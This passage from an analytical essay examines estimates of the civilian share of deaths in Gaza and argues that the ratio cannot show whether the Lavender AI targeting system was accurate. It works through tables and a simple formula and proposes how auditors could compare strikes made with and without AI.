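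The Forward's *There's a shocking new report on civilian deaths in Gaza* raises the more specific objection that the army never claimed the fighters it could name were the only ones it had killed. +972 Magazine acknowledges this, and reports that the database omits members the army could not identify and people who fought without belonging to either group. The calculation counts all these people as civilians.

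The total is also uncertain. DW notes that the ministry's toll excludes people buried under rubble and those who died of illness or starvation. The Forward cites a review in The Lancet, a medical journal, that put the true toll at up to 40 percent above the ministry's figure. The result depends heavily on which numbers one accepts:

| Fighters killed | Total killed | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|
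| 7,330, named and certainly dead | 53,000 | 86% |
| 8,900, including those probably dead | 53,000 | 83% |
| 17,000, an older army estimate without names | 53,000 | 68% |
| 20,000, the claim of the outgoing chief of staff | 53,000 | 62% |
| 8,900 | 74,200, if the toll was 40 percent too low | 88% |

The larger estimates of fighters killed deserve less trust than the database. An Israeli security source told +972 that the army had based its early figures largely on commanders' field reports, and another source described people being "promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". The Israeli newspaper Haaretz found that only ten of 200 people one division had reported as dead terrorists could be verified as Hamas operatives.

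Still, the 83 percent estimate assumes that no unnamed fighters died, and some surely did. Prime Minister Netanyahu's claim of roughly one civilian for each fighter would require about 26,500 dead fighters, 17,600 of them missing from the database. That is about two unnamed fighters for every named one, which is hard to believe without much better evidence.

### Why the ratio doesn't test Lavender's accuracy

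Some writers use the ratio in arguments about AI. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* cites it directly after stating that decision-support systems contributed to the high civilian toll. The systems may well have contributed, by making many more strikes possible. But we can't tell from the ratio whether they did, or whether the claim that Lavender was 90 percent accurate is true.

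Consider a simplified campaign in which each strike kills the person it was aimed at and an average of *k* civilian bystanders. If *p* is the precision of the target list, then

civilian share of the dead = (1 − *p* + *k*) / (1 + *k*).

Quite different target lists produce a civilian share of 83 percent:

| Precision of the target list | Bystanders killed per strike |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.9 |
| 90% | 4.3 |
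| 50% | 1.9 |
| 17% | 0 |

A target list with no errors would still be consistent with the ratio if commanders accepted about five civilian deaths per strike. According to +972 Magazine, the army authorised up to 20 for a junior operative and more than 100 for a senior commander. Actual deaths would vary, but these permissions show that the ratio can be very high even when the list names the right person.

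Many of the 53,000 died in attacks unrelated to Lavender, such as ground fighting and strikes on buildings, and some strikes missed their intended target. The civilian share of deaths also changed with the type of fighting. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF killed over 400 Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad terrorists since October* reports that at least half of those killed in the nine months after the October 2025 ceasefire were likely combatants. If so, the civilian share was far lower than in the earlier period, but this doesn't show that the software had improved.

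The database could provide a better test of Lavender than the ratio does. +972 Magazine's sources say that the database's list of members came from internal Hamas and Islamic Jihad documents acquired by the army. Auditors could take a random sample of the people Lavender marked in October 2023 and check how many appear in those documents. This check would rely less on the calls and contacts that produced Lavender's scores, but auditors would have to exclude any documents used to train Lavender and establish that the rest were membership records.

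### What a fair comparison would need

A military could answer much of this from its own records if it noted what AI did in each strike, not just whether it was used. The records would need separate labels for software that first detected the target, software that ranked it and software that only displayed a map, because these could have quite different effects.

Auditors would then compare strikes on similar targets, in similar places and under the same rules of engagement. In this invented example, AI is associated with less harm for each type of target and more harm overall:

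| | Strikes without AI | With civilian harm | Strikes with AI | With civilian harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in open country | 400 | 40 (10%) | 100 | 5 (5%) |
| Buildings in towns | 100 | 40 (40%) | 400 | 140 (35%) |
| Total | 500 | 80 (16%) | 500 | 145 (29%) |

The totals mislead because the military used AI mostly for strikes in towns, where strikes are more dangerous for civilians. If it chose AI for those strikes because they were harder, the fair comparison is within each row, and AI looks helpful. But if AI is the reason it attacked so many buildings in towns, the higher total is part of AI's effect. Auditors would have to publish both the matched rates and the totals, and find out why the mix of targets changed.

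Comparing strikes that used AI with those that did not would also require records of cancelled strikes. If an alert shows a family entering a house and the crew holds fire, the software has helped prevent civilian harm, but a list of completed strikes won't include the case. Investigators should not know whether a strike used AI, because knowing might lead them to examine one group of strikes more closely than the other.

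A military could then release counts by type of target, set of rules and use of AI, along with the number of strikes that investigators had examined. In Somalia, the US military is releasing less information. DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, reports a record number of strikes by December 2026 and that in 2025 Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm.
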